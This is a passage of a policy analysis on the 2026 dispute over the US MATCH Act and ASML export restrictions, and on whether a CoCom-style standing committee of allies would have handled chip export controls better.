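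The Dutch government first handled the bill as it had earlier American requests. By late June its ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In New York on 24 September, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was still confident of finding a solution with the American government, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML* (2026).

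The 2023 understanding was between governments, and the members of Congress who wrote the MATCH Act had no part in it. Sympathy from the White House or the Commerce Department could therefore help the Dutch only if the administration was willing to take the political risk of trying to stop a popular bill about China.

By late November the Dutch had made their objections public. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November, in a debate covered by Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an interest in a quarrel between the allies, but the remarks fit what Dutch ministers were telling Western media. On 27 November ten MPs proposed a motion calling on the cabinet to have the European Commission publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

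When EU trade ministers met on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cited POLITICO. Germany had earlier been reluctant to get involved, but this time its own companies were directly exposed. Zeiss, which supplies ASML, warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains.

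Šefčovič added that the EU's controls were effective and that there was no leakage. But the American complaint is mostly about sales and services that European rules allow. Even perfect enforcement would not stop sales of the machines that Congress cares about if they are not on a country's control list.

In early December the Dutch parliament wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The argument is usually that ASML funds its research from sales, and that Chinese manufacturers will build their own machines sooner if they cannot buy foreign ones. The bill partly addresses this concern because it is meant to restrict only equipment that China cannot yet make in volume at a comparable standard. The first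 House text fixes that comparison at the date of enactment. The committee's text does not, so under that version officials could take items off the list as Chinese companies caught up.

On 4 December the Dutch prime minister, Jetten, announced that the cabinet would send Congress its own letter. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the existing rules and agreements (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). For years Dutch ministers had declined to tell their own parliament what they had agreed with the Americans. Jetten was now citing agreements to persuade Congress to hold back, though most of its members could not check what they contained. In 1951 Congress had already refused to simply trust that allies were quietly cooperating on the embargo against the Soviet bloc.

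### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to a letter published by American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Since then, the bill's best chance of becoming law has been as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence-policy law. Lawmakers attach other bills to that act because few colleagues will reject the whole act over one provision.

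By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). According to the American Compass letter, a "stronger version" of the MATCH Act is in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill bring to the floor. Another letter from supporters, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, is more cautious, stating only that the amendment "is reported to include" it. In both letters, supporters urge Congress to keep the measure in the final law, which suggests that the House bill did not contain it.

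Sjoerdsma told parliament that the link to the defence bill had made Congress much more likely to adopt the measure soon, and that his main priority was to get it taken out. The measure was still a proposal when Jetten spoke on 4 December. Its details could change a good deal before a final vote, since the Senate and House texts differ by 90 days on the basic deadline. If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the Senate bill and until 28 August under the House committee's text, before any extension.

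### A flaw in the arrangement, or neglect?

One explanation for the dispute is that the informal arrangement made it inevitable, because nobody was obliged to close the gaps it left and they stayed open until Congress lost patience. This explanation fits the servicing dispute best. The Biden administration pressed the allies on servicing for about a year, while its experienced negotiators were still in place and backed by a serious threat, but did not get a matching rule. Since that effort had already failed in 2024, neglect after 2025 cannot explain the gap.

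It is less clear that informality was to blame. The Dutch and Japanese governments had commercial and legal reasons to let servicing continue, and for the same reasons they might have refused to sign a formal agreement. A written agreement would at least have shown whether they had promised to end it. Without one, American politicians who suspect bad faith and Dutch ministers who insist that they have kept their word may both be sincere.

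The other explanation is that the arrangement worked while the United States actively maintained it. Between October 2023 and January 2025, BIS kept revising its rules, American officials kept visiting, and the allies revised their lists in turn. Lipson's point about easy revision fits this period well. After that, the United States stopped issuing new equipment rules and the allies made few further additions.

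This second account explains the loss of momentum well, but not the gaps that Congress is angry about. The less accurate immersion machines, the servicing and the ordinary equipment for SMIC were all disputed, or at least known omissions, before Biden's officials left office. Better diplomacy in 2025 might have narrowed some of these gaps and would probably have given the administration something to show Congress, but the allies' growing sales in China would still have been an obstacle.

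The understanding has held up well on what the three governments agreed to in 2023, which was to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. It has survived two changes of Dutch cabinet and a change of US president. On servicing and ordinary equipment, the governments had either no agreement or one too vague to enforce, and the informal channel gave them no way to settle these issues except more persuasion or pressure.

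Formal bodies also weaken over time, often less visibly. Wassenaar still holds its annual meeting and publishes its control lists, but its members dropped etching and deposition machines from those lists years before the machines became strategically important again. CoCom had stricter rules, but it closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and its members no longer agreed on whom to restrict.

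## Would a standing committee have worked better?

For 44 years the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee on exports to communist countries. It had no treaty behind it and never published its lists, and for about the first three years its members did not admit that it existed. Its record is the best evidence on whether the three governments that agreed on chip controls in January 2023 could have met regularly and in private.

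### How CoCom worked

In 1949, Britain and France, alarmed by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, began negotiating with other European governments over a list of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. American officials were happy to let them lead, Casey writes, because they thought European leadership was more likely to succeed. By January 1950 nine countries had agreed on lists and set up CoCom in Paris, where their experts could talk from day to day. Membership eventually reached seventeen.

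Members changed the lists only by unanimous agreement, and each enacted the controls in its own law. A government that wanted to sell one of the most sensitive goods to a communist country had to ask the others for a "general exception", which any of them could veto. A government also could not license a sale that another member had already turned down. A declassified CIA paper confirms that none of these rules had legal force. The United States applied for more exceptions than any other member and vetoed more.

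If EUV machines had come under this procedure in 2018, the Dutch government would have had to consult the other members before it licensed ASML's sale to China, and a single American objection would have stopped it. Instead, American officials needed at least four rounds of talks. But the procedure would also have let the Netherlands and Japan block the licences that BIS gives Samsung and SK Hynix for American equipment in their Chinese factories.

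### Secrecy with a full table

The US government revealed CoCom's existence in 1953 to answer critics in Congress who thought the allies were not cooperating. Members still kept their lists secret, so researchers had to reconstruct them by comparing national rules. Outsiders now similarly compare the Dutch and Japanese lists to infer what officials agreed in 2023.

According to Casey, scholars credit CoCom's secrecy with some of its early successes. Opposition at home might have kept several European governments out of a public arrangement, and deniability may have protected them from Soviet retaliation. The allies had similar reasons for secrecy in 2023. But CoCom's founders kept their arrangement secret even with nine governments involved, so a wish for secrecy cannot by itself explain why Washington negotiated with each ally separately.

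A new committee would probably not stay secret for three years, but the January 2023 understanding became public within a day. The three governments did keep its terms secret, as CoCom's members had done with theirs.

A committee also gives its members a regular way to learn what the others will restrict, which separate talks do not. Michael Mastanduno argues in *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, that each West European government learned there, quickly and reliably, what the others were willing to embargo. It could then judge whether its own losses served a purpose or whether a neighbour would take the orders. The Dutch and the Japanese could compare promises about ASML and Nikon at the joint meeting in January 2023, but they had no regular occasion afterwards to check whether they were being kept.

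### How the embargo held and loosened

The first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War persuaded European governments to restrict far more than weapons through CoCom. By the mid-1950s they wanted looser controls, because they depended on trade with the East more than the United States did, and the committee removed some goods from its embargo. For most of the next forty years, members restricted goods with clear military uses and seldom widened the embargo.

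The CIA paper, from the early 1980s, lists several reasons why the controls kept loosening until 1979. The Soviet Union had learned to make some of the goods itself. Many members wanted the trade that came with détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, and countries outside CoCom were selling many of the controlled items. Governments that restrict chipmaking equipment face the same pressures, and a standing committee would not remove them.

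CoCom was also a modest organisation. The National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls* describes a 1983 meeting at which members discussed the Paris office's shortage of staff, space and equipment while quarrelling over a Siberian gas pipeline. They adopted continuous reviews of the control lists only in 1985. Chip controls would have needed such reviews from the start, since BIS rewrote its equipment rules twice in just over two years.

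American officials sometimes bypassed CoCom. From 1984 the United States worked with Japan, and later Canada, to coordinate limits on supercomputer exports that were stricter than CoCom's. Casey cites this as an example of how the United States used other channels to avoid disagreements inside CoCom. Advanced lithography, like supercomputers, has very few suppliers, so American officials might well have approached the Dutch government directly about EUV even if CoCom had survived.

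### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In 1980 Soviet buyers wanted Japanese machines that could cut propellers quiet enough to help submarines avoid detection. No CoCom member could legally sell them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold them anyway for about $17 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, made the computerised controllers. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that a small group of senior people at Toshiba Machine decided on the sale, made in 1983 and 1984, and arranged for false reports to the Japanese government.

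CoCom's members had the right rule, but they relied on each government to enforce it, and the Japanese government relied on what the exporter told it. Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. In one version, reported in King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, an employee of a company involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and eventually contacted CoCom in Paris. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. If the first version is right, the committee was useful simply because it had an office where someone could report a violation.

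Governments were slow to accept responsibility. Norway admitted violations in early 1987, but Japan did so only that summer, after months of "foot-dragging", according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (2014). Both countries then strengthened their laws. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the eight original machines had passed, so the convictions concerned parts and software supplied later. Japanese law in the 1980s thus already covered some of what a supplier provides after a sale, an issue close to today's dispute about servicing.

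The damage is hard to measure, and both the US government and Toshiba had an interest in how it was judged. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), the US government called the case a "graphic" example of the harm to collective security. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had the technology, and pointed to French equipment found there.

Anonymous congressional sources told the Los Angeles Times (*Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*) that US intelligence analysts believed Toshiba had sold Czechoslovakia a complete chip factory in 1979 and East Germany a more advanced assembly line in 1986. The intelligence reports were secret. If the allegations were true, a standing committee whose members held vetoes had failed to stop a company in a member country from exporting whole production lines.

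### What CoCom's members had in common

CoCom served a defence plan that most of its members already shared. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO decided in the early 1950s to offset the Soviet bloc's forces with better technology. That plan depended on keeping the technology out of Soviet hands. Members still disagreed about how much trade to stop. Mastanduno judged in 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, that little would sustain Western Europe's interest without a direct military threat, and CoCom closed two years later.

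The allies have no equivalent plan for China. James Lewis of CEPA argues that Russia is Europe's main security problem and that Washington's apparent accommodation of Moscow has made Europeans suspicious. But the difference is one of degree. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the Dutch trade minister told MPs in June 2026 that the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology.

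Trade with the Soviet Union and China was small during the Cold War, partly because their governments chose to isolate their economies. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) argues that this made CoCom's task much easier than the same task today. CoCom's history supports this argument, since members relaxed controls as trade with the East became more attractive. ASML, by contrast, depended heavily on sales to China by 2024.

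American aid only partly explains why CoCom's members cooperated. CoCom was already more than a year old when Congress passed its 1951 law on cutting off aid, and Britain and France had helped to start it. They were already receiving American aid, however, so they may have seen the risk of losing it without a law. In 1953 the US agency in charge of foreign aid denied that Washington had forced the controls on anyone, although it was unlikely to admit doing so. Aid and military protection probably helped to keep members complying after a common fear had brought them together.

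Governments that agree about a threat can also act without a committee. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, the United States announced sweeping export controls, and the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already said they would take parallel steps. Thirty-seven countries soon committed to similar rules, and in return BIS exempted them from a new foreign direct product rule. The group was open to others and gave no member a veto. Its members' controls did not match exactly. A study that Casey cites found that only about half of the product categories restricted by the EU or the United States were on both lists. Officials spent the following year bringing the controls closer together.

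### Proposals for a new committee

American officials have considered a smaller body for 25 years. Kenneth Juster, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, said in 2001 that he was exploring arrangements among a few key countries. After the attacks of 11 September that year, American officials shifted their focus to terrorists and other non-state groups. By August 2022 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, was advocating a "fifth regime" alongside Wassenaar and the three similar bodies. The United States reached the January 2023 understanding without creating one.

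CSIS published a proposal for a standing committee in late 2022, soon after the October rules. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, from July 2026, proposes a "CoCom 2.0" that would begin with chipmaking equipment and later cover the rest of the supply chain.

| | CoCom | CSIS, 2022 | Just Security, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Most of NATO, Japan, Australia | A coalition wider than Wassenaar, to bring in Singapore, Israel and Taiwan | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan |
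| Voting | Unanimity | Not specified | Not specified |
| Secrecy | Lists and proceedings unpublished | Not specified | Not specified |
| Servicing | Left to national law | Not specified | No separate rule; supports the MATCH Act, which restricts it |
| Enforcement | National authorities | Coordinated customs work and checks on end users | US controls on the exports of allies that do not align |
| Protection against retaliation | Deniability | None | No joint defence; matching allied rules would replace US claims over foreign goods |

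The voting rule matters more as membership grows, because under unanimity each added supplier brings another possible veto. Suppose each member other than the proposer has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a new control, independently of the rest. A proposal then succeeds with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of members. That is 81 per cent for three members, 59 per cent for six, 19 per cent for seventeen and about 1 per cent for 42. These figures are invented, and real governments influence one another.

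Leaving suppliers out also creates gaps in the controls. In 2022 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that Chinese customers could get alternatives to some American tools from Japan and from a European company in Singapore. A committee of three would have covered nearly all advanced lithography, but it would have missed some sources of deposition or inspection machines and the German companies that supply ASML.

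Just Security relies heavily on the STRIDE Act, another US bill, which a House committee approved in April 2026. The bill would require the State Department to seek common objectives with allies on equipment, materials and design software. A US law can require American officials to hold talks, but it cannot make other countries attend or set a voting rule for the talks.

The article also suggests trade agreements as an incentive. In a recent agreement with Washington, Taiwan promised to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations in exchange for better trading terms. The Netherlands could not easily make the same deal, because the EU negotiates trade agreements for all its members.

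Just Security argues that matching allied controls would make the American rule unnecessary, and so remove Beijing's grounds for using the April 2026 regulations on foreign law against companies. That would help a company like ASML, but it would not stop China from withholding minerals, which requires no such grounds. Including Taiwan as a member might itself provoke Beijing, and the article proposes no joint response if it did.

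### Pax Silica

In 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group with a different purpose. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and computing capacity that AI needs. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its declaration at the start, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF.

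The Dutch attended the launch but signed only on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, had gone to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. The cabinet hoped that showing itself to be a reliable partner would help convince Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough.

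The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention export controls or licences, either in the December 2025 text, which NE Global reprints, or in a later version on a Lithuanian government website. Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, nevertheless calls Pax Silica an initiative to coordinate export controls, and NE Global, in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, expected early work on joint policies.

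In the closest passage, on protecting sensitive technologies, signatories of the December text recognise the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" against "countries or entities of concern". The later version refers to "cooperation" on enforcement and omits the countries of concern. Both versions leave each government's policies unchanged, so a country with no rule on servicing would have nothing to enforce. It is unclear which version the Dutch signed, but neither would oblige them to refuse a licence.

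Before the EU joined Pax Silica, European governments made sure that joining would not affect their export controls. France held up the decision to join in March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission later assured member states that the declaration was "not legally binding" and that joining would not affect export controls under the EU's dual-use law. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips free of American export restrictions. The Dutch government's announcement, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), promises jobs, investment and resilience but does not mention export controls.

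Pax Silica is a poor guide to how China would treat members of an export control committee, because its declaration restricts no sales and so gives Beijing little reason to punish anyone. It does show that allies will openly join an American technology group that many people see as aimed at China. Japan signed while China was already holding back yttrium.

### What a small committee could have saved

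A committee of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could have met in private from 2023, kept confidential minutes and left each government to issue its own rules. It would not have needed a treaty, and the three governments could have reached their first agreement just as fast by making the January meeting the first of a series.

A standing committee would have given the officials who took over in 2025 an agreed record of the promises, which ministers could have shown to selected legislators in confidence. Ministers would have lost some deniability, but there is little evidence that silence protected the allies.

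Regular meetings might also have closed some gaps sooner. Just Security says the delay between the understanding and the later Dutch rules let Chinese companies stockpile older immersion machines. From late 2023 ASML needed a US licence to send some of these machines to advanced factories, so Just Security overstates the gap when it describes them as effectively unlicensed until September 2024. Still, a committee could have compared draft rules and set a common starting date, which would have left buyers less time to stockpile.

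Unanimity could also have made controls more durable. If removing an item from a common list needs everyone's consent, one government cannot relax its controls without openly breaking with the others. But the same rule would have let the Dutch or the Japanese block a ban on servicing. CSIS found that US allies generally have the legal power to add chip controls, so gaps in those controls are at least partly a matter of willingness. A committee could have recorded a government's refusal to restrict servicing but not overcome it.

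A small confidential committee would probably have kept most of the benefits of the informal channel and reduced the confusion about who had promised what. It would have done much less about the sales and services that Congress now wants to stop.

### Why no government has built one

The US government had little reason to give its allies a vote, especially on its own export licences, when it could press each of them separately.

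The allies had more to gain from meeting together, but they wanted to keep their discretion over controls. Sjoerdsma told MPs in June 2026 that international consultation is normal and that the Netherlands seeks agreement with as many countries as possible. He added that each country ultimately decides which controls its security requires. That position is compatible with a forum for discussion but not with a foreign veto over Dutch licences.

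Some allies may prefer an American rule to a seat on a committee. In an interview quoted by Casey, Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, said that some allies resent the reach of US law, while others welcome it because they lack the powers or political support to act themselves. The Dutch do not fit well in the second group, since they took back licensing of two ASML models from Washington in 2024.

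A standing committee would also have to settle who represents Europe. EU governments regard export control as a matter of national security and often sideline the Commission, according to CEPA's *Export Controls*, but updating the common EU list takes about a year and involves Brussels. Having the Netherlands and Germany as the members would exclude the Commission, which does not issue the licences but would need to be a member for Brussels to have a seat.

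Time was probably a smaller obstacle. Lewis notes that Wassenaar took almost three years to negotiate, but its founders were bringing in Russia and other former enemies. CoCom's founders, who were already allies, needed about a year. Estevez stayed at BIS for two years after the January 2023 understanding, but a committee may have seemed unnecessary while officials kept talking and the allies kept revising their lists. By 2026 the gaps were clear, but Lewis thought a year of American attacks on NATO had made it much harder to ask its members for help with China.
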